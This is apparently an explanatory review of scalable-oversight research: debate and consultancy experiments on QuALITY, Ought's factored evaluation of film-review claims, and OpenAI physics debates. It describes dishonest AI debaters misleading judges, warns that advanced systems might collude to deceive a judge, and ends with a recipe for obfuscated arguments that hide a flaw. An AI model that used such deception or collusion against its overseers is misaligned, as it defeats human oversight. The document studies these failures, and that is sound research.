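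When GPT-4 replaced the experts, the difference disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less of the story than the experts did, repeated quotations, and engaged poorly with its opponent's arguments. Dishonest GPT-4 consultants also fooled the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants.

Accuracy alone makes these judges look better than they were. Each judge received a score of

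log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but the averages in the other three conditions were between −1.16 and −1.24. Those judges would have scored better by flipping a coin at the start. They lost part of the score to the charge for extra turns and part to confident mistakes, since a judge who gives the right answer only a 5% chance scores about −4.3 before that charge.

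In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained both the debater and the judge. Versions of Claude 2 wrote one argument for each answer without seeing the opposing argument. Training rewarded the debater for arguments that convinced the judge, and taught the judge to predict the right answers. On 500 questions not used in training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A "blind" judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%, even after similar training. Since 67% is well above chance, the wording of the questions and answers must have contained clues to the right answer.

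*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best results with language models as debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a program kept the one most likely to persuade a judge. Each debate had three rounds and a limit of 900 words in total. The human test used 47 questions and 21 judges, whom the researchers had chosen from 30 for their agreement with other judges and the quality of their explanations. These judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, and they could tell fairly well when they were likely to be right. In debates where they only read the transcript, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and their accuracy on those was 94%.

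| Experiment | Experts | Judge | With debate | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | People | People with brief access to the text | 72.2% | 74.8% with snippets but no arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2, trained | Claude 2, trained | 77.7% | 67.0% with the question and answers only |
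| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 76% | 54% with consultancy, 48% with the question and answers only |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% with consultancy, 60% with the question and answers only |

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each experiment compared debate with. In Parrish and colleagues' study, the judges without arguments could still look at the story and the snippets, so the experiment measured only what the arguments added to that evidence. In the later experiments, the judges learned about the story only from the experts, and almost any honest information will help a judge who otherwise knows nothing. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) criticizes the unaided judge as a baseline because that judge sees less than one who reads a debate. The rise from 48% to 76% in Khan and colleagues'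 experiment therefore combines the benefit of having two opponents with the benefit of learning anything about the story.

Consultancy is a fairer comparison because the judge also receives arguments and quotations. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that it also resembles the ordinary situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. But a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is much less reliable than most advisers, so it isn't hard for debate to do better than consultancy.

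The experts' skill also seems to matter. Khan and colleagues compared many debaters and found that judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. This fits Michael and colleagues' results, where replacing GPT-4 with skilled people improved debate and made consultancy worse. A skilled consultant arguing for the wrong answer misleads judges more because no opponent is there to rebut the argument. However, Radhakrishnan saw no clear rise in accuracy with stronger debaters, so the pattern is not fully consistent even on QuALITY.

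### What the verified quotations contribute

In most of these experiments, a program or the debating website showed the judge which quotations came from the text. Khan and colleagues tested how much this mattered by giving a language-model judge three kinds of debate. Accuracy was highest when the experts could only quote, lower when they could both quote and argue, and lowest when they could only argue. The order was the same for consultancy. The experts' arguments therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one.

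A judge who has never read the story cannot detect an invented plot, so an expert defending the wrong answer could make up a consistent story in which that answer is correct. The honest expert could only offer a different story. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that their results hold only where experts can give the judge verified evidence.

Verifying quotes stops people from inventing passages, but they can still quote selectively. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants quoted more of the story in each round than the two debaters did together, but the consultants' judges were less accurate. In 52% of the roughly 25 consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge could not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing sentence. Debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so debate judges did not succeed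 by reading most of it piece by piece.

An opponent can still choose evidence badly. In 46% of the wrongly judged human debates, the honest debater failed to make good use of what was available. Khan and colleagues also found that when honest debaters lost, their usual weakness was a poor choice of quotations. In a quarter of the wrongly judged human debates, the judge made the mistake of stopping after one round, before either side could reply to the other.

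The success of quotations without arguments is encouraging for factored evaluation. The last judge in the Habakkuk example compared two quotations and needed no persuasive prose. A factored judge would also see less of the rhetoric that helped the wrong side. But somebody still has to connect the quotation to the claim, and the story about the alien ship shows that a false connection can look reasonable. QuALITY judges could weigh all the quotations together, so their accuracy doesn't show how well a chain of judges would do if each checked only one connection.

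### Tasks with an article, without an article and with images

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps when there is nothing to quote. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, all reduced to two possible answers:

- Three tasks had an article that the experts could read and the judge could not. These were QuALITY, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles called BoolQ, and a version of the difficult science test GPQA in which an expert's explanation of the correct answer served as the article.
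- Five tasks had no article. They covered general knowledge, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and the ordinary version of GPQA. The judge saw everything that the experts saw, but was often a weaker model.
- One task, MMMU, combined college-level questions with images, which the judge and the experts could all see.

Kenton and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the experts and four models as judges, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. They compared debate and consultancy with the judge's direct answer, and on the article tasks they also let the judge read the article.

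Debate produced higher accuracy than consultancy on both the article and the no-article tasks. How debate compared with a direct answer depended much more on the task. The table compares debate with the judge answering alone, without the article.

| Judge | Tasks with a hidden article | Tasks with no article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
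| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges for tasks without an article. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the experts and so could not benefit from their help. The two informative judges gained little or nothing from debate. Only one comparison showed a significant gain, and its p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence when there are several comparisons.

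Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the image task, and debate and direct answers did not differ significantly there either (p = 0.11). Consultancy did worst, though the paper is inconsistent about whether it did significantly worse than debate.

Even on the article tasks, every judge did best by reading the article and answering the question directly. Debate is useful on such tasks only when the article is too long for the judge to read or the judge has no access to it.

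Assigning half the experts to a wrong answer also exaggerates how often an adviser is wrong. Kenton and colleagues looked separately at cases where the expert defended the answer it would have chosen itself. The expert chose correctly on 88% of questions with an article, 84% of those without one, and 71% of those with images, so a judge who always accepted its choice would be right equally often. Judges tended to accept a single consultant's choice, and wrong choices convinced them about as easily as right ones. Adding an opponent made them much better at rejecting wrong choices but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. On the article tasks, this made debate less accurate overall than a consultant free to choose its answer. Which method is better therefore depends on how often the expert is wrong and how serious a missed error is.

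#### What goes wrong when there is nothing to quote

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro judged wrongly, all from tasks with no article. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles that state a few rules and ask whether a conclusion follows. The judge made a logical error in 11 of those 12. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the opposing argument, but the judge failed to recognise that the objection was correct. To do so, it had to work through the logic itself, whereas on QuALITY an objection often comes with a sentence from the story that the judge can read.

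The other twelve debates concerned common misconceptions. In six of them the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by interpreting it in a way that suited the wrong answer. In one, nobody could have judged the debate without outside information.

Success on hidden texts is therefore a poor predictor of success on tasks without verified quotations. The comparison is confounded, because the tasks without an article lacked quotations and also gave the judge all the information at the start, which left less to gain. Still, Kenton and colleagues suspected that the quotation tool accounted for most of the success on QuALITY, and they noted that extra rounds of debate had not helped there. If judges can decide after the opening statements, the experiments hardly test whether an expert can expose the flaws in an opponent's reply, which is what debate is supposed to add.

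The QuALITY results probably carry over to other questions that a long document settles, such as whether a contract permits something or what a set of records shows. Khan and colleagues suggested that simulators or experimental data could serve the same purpose as quotations in mathematics and physics. That might work for some questions, but the judge would also have to understand what the simulation or data implied.

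### Results with newer models

All the models in these experiments are now old, and stronger ones may be better at both arguing and judging. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how models' performance as debaters and judges changes as their general ability increases. The trends were similar on QuALITY and on the logic puzzles of PrOntoQA, which suggests that better models could help even where there is no article. On BoolQ, performance was mostly flat for both debaters and judges, possibly because models already know many of the facts in its Wikipedia articles, so the hidden text matters less.

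The same study also compared debate with three other games between an overseer and a stronger system. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength, but the rates for all four games fell as the stronger system improved. Engels and colleagues assumed that the two experts in a debate really oppose each other, but warned that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. This warning applies equally to factored evaluation.

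*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studies problems with no hidden text. The judge sees the problem and a stronger model's proposed answer, and in debate also sees a critic's argument. The paper's positive result is a reason not to treat Kenton and colleagues' findings as final.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges correct their judgements but did not help weaker models do so. The experiment used the same debater throughout and measured how accurate each judge was on the topic before the debate. The result is a reason for caution about experiments such as Kenton and colleagues', in which weak models stand in for human judges.

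### A 2026 test that divides the question

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, came closer to the structure of factored evaluation. They tried out prover-estimator debate, a variant designed to stop a dishonest expert from hiding a flaw in a subclaim that is too hard to refute. On QuALITY it worked as follows:

1. The root claim is that a particular answer to the question is correct.
2. One model, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims.
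3. Another model, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
4. The prover picks the subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and splits that one next.
5. When the process reaches a simple claim, a stronger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, decides whether it is true.

Training penalised the estimator by (y − p)², where p is its probability and y is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. An estimator that always outputs 50% would have an average penalty of 0.25. Training rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and for splits that led to correct answers.

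Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no clear trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the untrained model. In a sample debate, the prover's first subclaim did not represent the root claim, and the next one had little to do with the first. The estimator answered close to 50% every time.

Guan and Hou interpreted the failure as a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what this kind of training can teach. Their evidence is too limited to establish that. The main experiment used a model with only one billion parameters for both roles. Runs with three and eight billion parameters showed the same problems, but 120 rounds of training took four days with the largest model. The trees were shallow, the verdicts on the final claims were noisy, and the training did not directly reward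 sensible subclaims. Guan and Hou also did not test hidden flaws, the problem the method is meant to solve.

The test also differed from the other QuALITY experiments because the estimator had the passage in its prompt. It could not reliably judge short claims about the passage, so the result provides little evidence about judges who can't see the text. Guan and Hou recommended starting with claims that a program can check exactly, such as whether a passage contains a given quotation. The estimator could then learn to judge well-formed subclaims before facing an opponent.

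## Claims about what a film reviewer meant

The album-review trees had grown too large to finish, so Ought next ran a much smaller experiment using reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. Ought's staff wrote a short argument about each review in advance, so the judges only had to rate the steps. Ought published the results in January 2020. The experiment is still the most direct test of whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell if its conclusion is true.

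Writing the arguments in advance made the trees easy to finish, but it narrowed the test. The judges asked no questions of their own, and they rated claims one at a time instead of choosing between two answers. The experiment is therefore evidence about judging isolated steps and recombining the verdicts, but not about whether judges can find the right subquestions.

### Building a claim tree

An expert read a randomly chosen review and wrote a root claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or equally sure that it was false. One such claim was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then made a case for the claim, even if it was false. Ought called this case a claim tree and compared three depths:

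- At depth 0, the judge sees the root claim and nothing else.
- At depth 1, the judge also sees quotations from the review that support the root claim, and others that count against it.
- At depth 2, several subclaims support the root claim, and each subclaim has its own quotations for and against.

A second expert, who had also read the review, supplied the rebuttals, which also had to be quotations. This expert could use them to suggest that the review did not support the root claim or a subclaim, or that the first expert had taken a quotation out of context. A judge at depth 1 saw at most 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttal.

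At depth 2, no judge saw the whole review. Some judges saw the root claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely that subclaim was.

### Turning the ratings into a verdict

At least four people rated each step from 0% to 100%. Ought turned their ratings into a verdict using a percentile and a threshold.

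A lower percentile gives sceptical judges more weight. If four judges rate a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile of their ratings is 17.5% and the 50th is 25%. The step passes if the chosen percentile is above the threshold. The tree passes only if every step does, so one failed step makes the method classify the root claim as false.

Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that are true. It was willing to lose some recall, the share of true claims that are accepted, because it considered accepting a false claim worse than rejecting a true one. Ought used the experts' own opinions of the root claims as the ground truth.

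### What the judges could tell

Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had at least four ratings for every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. Ought collected 2,722 judgements, 1,552 of them about the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees.

Judges who saw only the root claim could not tell true claims from false ones. Their median rating was 50% for both, and when they had to choose true or false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. This is a cleaner starting point than in some of the QuALITY experiments, where judges could infer part of the solution from the wording of the questions and answers.

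For each depth, Ought then looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%. The figures for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile and threshold | 72nd, 59% | 30th, 69% | 1st, 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
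| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, the method was right ten times out of eleven when it accepted a claim, but it rejected more than half of the true claims. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

However, Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data. It had set a threshold beforehand, based on earlier work, but the set-up had changed too much for that threshold to be useful. In the depth-0 column, where judges had no evidence at all, the same kind of search found a setting with perfect precision, which shows how much it can exaggerate a method's precision. Even without the search, ten out of eleven is a small sample, compatible with a true precision from about 59% to nearly 100%.

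Other settings gave much worse results at depth 2, and Ought called the method brittle for this reason. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision was 0.60, recall 0.50 and accuracy 0.59. With the 50th percentile and a threshold of 75%, precision was again 0.60, but recall fell to 0.25. Accepting claims at random would have given a precision of about 0.49.

The best setting uses the 1st percentile of the ratings for each step, which is practically the lowest rating when a step has seven or eight judges. A tree had about 32 ratings on average, and a single one below roughly 23% could cause the claim to be rejected. This rule is strange because the verdict depends partly on how many people rate a step. Each extra judge adds another chance of a very low rating, and Ought did not keep the number of judges per step constant.

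There is some evidence of a real signal that doesn't depend on this setting. At the 25th percentile, nine trees for false claims had a step that scored below 25%, compared with one tree for a true claim. So judges found the bad step in some bad arguments, but most trees for false claims had no step that scored that low.

Depth 2 did not clearly beat depth 1. In the table, it accepted one more true claim and one fewer false one. It also had some advantages, since judges of its root claims could see up to 400 characters of subclaims, though part of this was standard wording, and the experts were told to write claims that suited depth-2 trees. The experiment therefore supports showing judges some evidence, but it doesn't show that splitting an argument further helps.

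### The arithmetic of the weakest step

Rejecting a claim for one bad step makes sense if the claim needs every step. But the larger the tree, the more likely this rule is to reject a true claim. Suppose judges wrongly reject 10% of sound steps, and that these mistakes are independent. A true claim whose tree has n steps is then accepted with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 66% for 4 steps and 12% for 20. For true claims with 20-step trees to be accepted as often as those with 4-step trees, judges would have to reject only about 2% of sound steps.

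Larger trees reject more false claims as well, but this does not make an accepted claim more trustworthy. Suppose a false claim has exactly one flawed step and judges miss the flaw 30% of the time. The claim survives with probability

0.9ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.3,

so a true claim is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 times as likely to survive, whatever n is. If half the claims are true, precision stays at 75% while recall shrinks towards zero. Under these assumptions, the only reason to build a larger tree is that its smaller steps are easier to judge.

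Ought hoped that a depth-5 tree would eventually settle more claims reliably than a depth-2 tree. If each claim had three subclaims until the tree reached the quotations, a depth-5 tree would have 121 steps. For true claims to survive 66% of the time, judges could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 290. The judges in the experiment probably rejected sound steps far more often. A recall of 0.42 with an average of 4.2 steps corresponds to rejecting about 19% of steps, though some of those rejections were correct because the experts had built the trees badly.

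The rival expert could instead pick a single step to contest, much as the experts in the album-review experiment agreed to explore one branch. The judges would then have one chance to reject a sound argument by mistake instead of twenty. But a rival who wants to defeat a true claim will pick the step that judges are most likely to get wrong, where their error rate could be far above 10%.

The rule is also too strict for claims with several independent pieces of support. If three separate remarks show that a reviewer enjoyed a film, a mistake about one of them still leaves two. The claim-checking program in *ToE* (2026), which also builds trees, weights each subclaim by importance and passes the scores up the tree. With equal weights, three subclaims at 90% and one at 10% average 70%, which is reasonable if they are separate pieces of evidence but far too high if the claim needs all four.

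### Judges who disagree about a single step

People who saw the same step disagreed widely about whether it was valid, although Ought had expected that asking several people would smooth out occasional errors. They tended to rate true claims higher than false ones, but they were too generous overall. Most average ratings were above 50%, even for claims the experts considered false. Some true claims seemed obvious to everyone, but no false claim was as obviously false. If Ought had used the average rating for each step, it would have accepted more false claims, which explains why the best setting relied on the harshest judge.

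The judges' generosity is understandable, because a judge who sees a claim next to quotations picked to support it will usually find some support there. The experts were much surer that their false claims were false, but they had read the review.

Later studies have also found low agreement about single steps. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) applied a similar rule to reasoning written by language models, counting a chain as correct only if evidence fully supported its factual steps and all its logical steps were valid. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), was 0.49 for steps that needed evidence and 0.46 for logical steps. The paper separated out steps for which no three annotators chose the same label.

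Agreement was far lower in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three annotators rated from 1 to 5 how comprehensively language models had carried out each step of the legal reasoning. Their alpha was only 0.09, although 87% of their ratings were within one point of each other. When nearly all scores are similar, annotators will usually be close together even if they can't agree on which steps are better. A weakest-step rule requires them to agree on which step is worst.

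Whether more judges would help depends on whether the disagreement is noise. Ought thought the wide spread meant the task was probably unclear to participants, and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. If that is right, better instructions and more judges should help. But *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) describes earlier work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people kept disagreeing about what a text implies even as the researchers collected more ratings and varied the context. If the disagreement here is of that kind, adding judges would show more precisely how opinion divides but wouldn't settle which side is right.

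Replacing people with language models might not solve this. Xu gave four models claims with evidence on both sides and let them answer that the evidence was conflicting. On 150 such claims from one dataset, the models still chose "supported" or "refuted" 21% to 48% of the time. When Xu asked again in a fresh context whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the models recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong. A step with a supporting quotation and a rebuttal similarly has evidence on both sides, so a model might notice the rebuttal and still ignore it in its verdict. However, Xu relied on the dataset's own labels without checking them independently.

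### Schoolchildren, brats and a cancelled quotation

To understand the errors, Ought looked at the depth-2 trees using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that the method had accepted and 12 true claims that it had rejected. (Its table of results for the same setting implies eight false acceptances, so the counts of causes below follow the list of nine.)

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotations, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Someone who sees only these quotations could easily picture teenagers, but the reviewer was describing immature adults in their twenties. Other parts of the review make this fairly clear, such as the detail that one member of the group is a college graduate.

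Ought described the pattern in terms of probability. If S is the claim, q is the quotation and t is the whole text, then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The quotation on its own makes the claim likely, but the rest of the review offsets that evidence. In the gold-price forecast discussed earlier, the checker was missing one condition, and adding it fixed the claim. Here the missing context may be scattered over a review of about 5,000 characters, while the rebuttal was limited to 200. A slightly higher limit would solve the problem in some cases, where a quotation of 300 characters would have been enough, but in others no short passage would be enough.

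Irony and figurative language make this worse. Three of the nine false acceptances involved ambiguous or figurative evidence, and the literal reading often seemed more plausible without context.

### A gap that no quotation can show

Another false claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The expert's four subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised what the film says about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism, described the political reaction to it, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban.

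These claims seem to add up to the root claim, but none of them establishes what the reviewer was excited about, which was the film's artistic treatment of history. The argument moves from the reviewer being glad that the film is spreading to the reviewer being glad that its politics are spreading, and the judges didn't notice that the second doesn't follow from the first.

The rival expert could not point it out, because Ought allowed only quotations as rebuttals and the review contains no passage saying "this is not about the politics". The writers who rebutted the bounty-hunter argument on QuALITY had a similar problem, but they could state in their own words that the story never mentions bounty hunters. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false acceptances.

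Building a larger tree of the same kind would not help with the China claim, because more support for the four subclaims would not strengthen the inference from them to the root claim. The rival needs to be allowed to speak.

Ought itself proposed that a rebuttal could be a claim, with its own supporting quotations and rebuttal. The rival could then write that the reviewer praises the film's art and not its politics, and quote a passage about the art. For the claim about the activists, the rival could write that they are adults and quote the reference to a college graduate.

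The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* develops a theory of debate that fits these cases. A "defeater" is a counterargument that undoes an earlier argument. After each turn, a person evaluates the new contribution assuming nothing will defeat it, and the other side then tries to defeat it. Defeaters can have defeaters too. A judge could accept the quotation about brats for the moment and change the verdict when the rival mentions the graduate. The theory assumes that if an argument is bad, somebody can describe what is wrong with it. The rival could do this for the China claim, but not under a rule that allows only quotations.

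Rebuttals in words bring back the persuasive prose that helped the wrong side more than the right one in Khan and colleagues' experiment. But the Ebert failures suggest that some flaws need a sentence of explanation, and the safest form is probably a short claim that a different judge checks against a quotation. *ART* (2026) describes a later program that uses trees of supporting and attacking arguments, in which a language model sets each argument's strength by comparing pairs of arguments. The program allows explanations, but the paper does not test how well human judges resist bad ones.

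### Praise spread over a paragraph

The method also rejected true claims when the evidence for them was indirect. Ought gave the example of a paragraph about a character, Ruth, a decent person who suffers one indignity after another. She deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works and gets stuck in traffic near a truck belching smoke, and a stranger in a bar who had seemed nice spoils a book for her. No single sentence reveals much about the quality of the film, but the paragraph as a whole is positive.

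Similarly, a reviewer might spend two paragraphs describing what makes a film avant-garde without using the word. Ought considered this a basic limitation of factored evaluation with small trees, and expected larger trees to leave room to discuss such nuances.

Dividing the claim into subclaims may work when somebody can explain the effect in words. One subclaim could be that the reviewer describes Ruth's troubles with sympathy, another that the reviewer expects a scene to move the audience, and a judge could check each against a sentence. But if the praise lies in the tone of the whole passage, each sentence is weak evidence on its own, and the judge at the top sees only summaries of the sentences and never experiences the tone. In this case it would be simpler to let one judge read the whole paragraph, which has only about 750 characters. That solution isn't available for an impression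 that builds up over a whole book.

### Which errors larger trees could cure

Ought listed several causes for most of the errors, so the numbers below overlap.

| Cause | Number of trees | Remedy that Ought proposed |
|---|---|---|
| *False claims accepted (9)* | | |
| Judges overlooked missing evidence | 8 | Rebuttals as claims, better instructions and training |
| A single step was too complex | 8 | Practice and feedback, simpler steps in larger trees |
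| Ambiguous or figurative evidence | 3 | Rebuttals as claims, training |
| The root claim was not clearly false | 3 | Several people review the claim first |
| Poorly chosen rebuttals | 2 | Quality control |
| *True claims rejected (12)* | | |
| Ambiguous or indirect evidence | 6 | Deeper trees |
| The root claim was not clearly true | 5 | Several people review the claim first |
| The tree gave no clear evidence | 3 | Several people review the tree |
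| A claim was ambiguous or poorly defined | 3 | Several people review the tree |
| Subclaims were too specific | 3 | Several people review the tree |

Ought proposed larger trees to address two of these causes, complex steps and indirect evidence, but how many errors they would prevent is unclear. Seven of the eight trees with an overly complex step also had missing evidence that the judges overlooked. Of the six true claims with indirect evidence, five had another fault, such as a vague claim. Larger trees would also have more steps, and misjudging one could make the verdict wrong, so judges would need to become much more reliable.

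Some errors had little to do with the structure of the trees. Experts' mistakes in writing claims, subclaims and quotations contributed to eight of the 12 wrong rejections, and careful checking could probably prevent many of these mistakes. For example, if a subclaim goes slightly further than the film review supports, the weakest-step rule rejects the root claim, even when a more modest subclaim would have been enough.

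In eight of the 21 errors, the truth of the root claim was debatable on a second look, although the expert had been at least 90% sure of the answer after reading the whole review. Some of the method's "errors" may therefore be reasonable verdicts that differ from one person's reading. What a reviewer meant is still a question about a text, but its answer is less certain than what the *MythBusters* team said about pykrete.

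Ought had not tried any of its remedies when it published the results, and said it could not be confident that they would work.

### How far the results carry over

Ought warned against applying the findings to a broad set of claims. The expert who wrote each root claim also built its tree, and these experts were Ought employees who understood the purpose of the experiment, which may have biased them. Because the trees were small, the claims also had to stay close to the text, so the results may be weak evidence about claims that require longer inferences. In response to the worry that the claims were convenient, Ought argued that the mixed results made it unlikely that it had happened to choose an especially easy set. That is fair, but if the claims did suit the method and most of the true ones still failed, claims that other people write would probably do worse.

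Some judges may also have known more than they should have, because many people in the Ebert experiment rated several steps of the same tree, even though Ought (2019) reported having more than 60 participants for its experiments. Ought tried to avoid this in its scheduling, asked people whether earlier work had given them extra context, and excluded their ratings if it had. It also made small changes to the instructions during the experiment, but did not think they had affected the results much.

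The experts may also have been worse at defending false claims than true ones, so judges could have rejected the false claims because of clumsy arguments. Skilled deception would then be harder to catch than the table suggests. Ought recommended that future experimenters check for this, write claims independently of the trees, and fix the percentile and threshold in advance.

### No follow-up

In its report, Ought described future experiments, including direct comparisons of different depths and eventually tests of claims about entire collections of books. It does not seem to have run them. In November 2020, Ought said it had finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, before the report came out, and had since built Elicit, a tool for forecasters. In *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), Ought still counted factored evaluation among the "yet unproven approaches" to training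 machines on hard qualitative questions. The later posts on Ought's *Updates* page are about funding, forecasting, Elicit and a software library for splitting up tasks with language models.

In Ought's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in August 2022, staff said that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism, and they mentioned film reviews as one option. When an experiment failed, they could not easily tell whether they should have simplified the task further or whether the mechanism didn't work. Their findings also seemed to depend heavily on assumptions about the task and were unlikely to hold in real use.

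A few years after Evans announced the Ebert results, Wei Dai commented that they were not very conclusive and asked whether there had been any updates. Nobody else appears to have published a replication. Guan and Hou's 2026 experiment divided claims into subclaims but did not repeat Ought's test of people who see only one step.

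## Physics and mathematics problems that need a long argument

Most problems in physics and mathematics have a right answer but no text to quote, whereas the judges of the Ebert claims could see real sentences from the reviews. For example, does the water level in a glass fall, rise or stay the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts? It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and melting hardly changes the weight. A judge who doesn't know this principle has to learn it from the experts, one of whom may be lying.

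In late 2019, Barnes and colleagues ran debates at OpenAI on questions like this one. They used *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little calculation. Their debates were closer to factored evaluation than the QuALITY debates were, because the judge decided only the last round, which was supposed to be about one narrow claim. The judge could still read earlier rounds for context.

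### How dishonest debaters escaped

Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read a debate and decide. They chose this target over a statistically significant gain over unaided judges because they wanted the honest debater to have a clear advantage whatever the dishonest one tried. Their first debates, which were free-form, did not work reliably, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them. The team then looked for the causes one at a time and changed the rules to remove them. They published the problems and the rule changes, but no success rate.

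A dishonest debater's simplest trick was to evade a question by ignoring it, or by pretending not to understand it and asking another. Barnes and colleagues responded by dividing the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters state a few short claims and object to each other's. One disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

This made it harder to change the subject, but debaters could still exploit vague wording. One problem involved a floating iceberg with a large air bubble. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't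 increase. The debater could switch between these meanings depending on which step of the argument was attacked.

The remedy was "cross-examination", in which the honest debater may question a copy of the opponent from the moment it made the statement, before it knew which half it would have to defend. If the copy means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the conclusion about spilling, and if it means the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the increase in displacement. If different copies give different answers, the judge can see the contradiction. Developers can easily copy an AI system, but for human debates the team proposed questioning a partner who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

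A dishonest debater can also make only true claims that together suggest something false. Barnes and Christiano's solution, described in *Debate update* (December 2020), is to add to every round the question of which answer is better, given what the debaters have said in that round. The honest debater can move the debate to that question and explain why the claims don't support the conclusion. The rival expert needed this option for the Ebert claim about the film banned in China. But the judge then has to consider several claims together, which splitting was supposed to avoid.

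When claims are only probable, picking the better-looking answer rewards exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The exaggerated figure will look better whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored probabilities by how much evidence the outcome gave for one debater over the other. Under a logarithmic rule of this kind, the exaggerator gains about 0.02 points if the claim is true and loses about 5.3 if it is false, and so loses points on average.

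### A flaw that neither side can find

None of these rules helps an honest debater who knows that the opponent's conclusion is wrong but can't say where the argument fails. Barnes had this problem when she played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. She believed that without friction both must squirt equally far, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could plausibly argue from Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, that one pipe had higher pressure and so a longer jet. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not identify the mistake.

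Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They also gave a general recipe for producing such arguments:

1. Start with the false conclusion that you have to defend.
2. Pick a related subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true and that would support the conclusion if it were true.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the conclusion. At least one of these must be wrong, but you don't know which.
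4. Defend each of them in the same way, and keep going.

The result is a large tree of plausible steps with very few flaws. The honest debater knows there is a flaw somewhere but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

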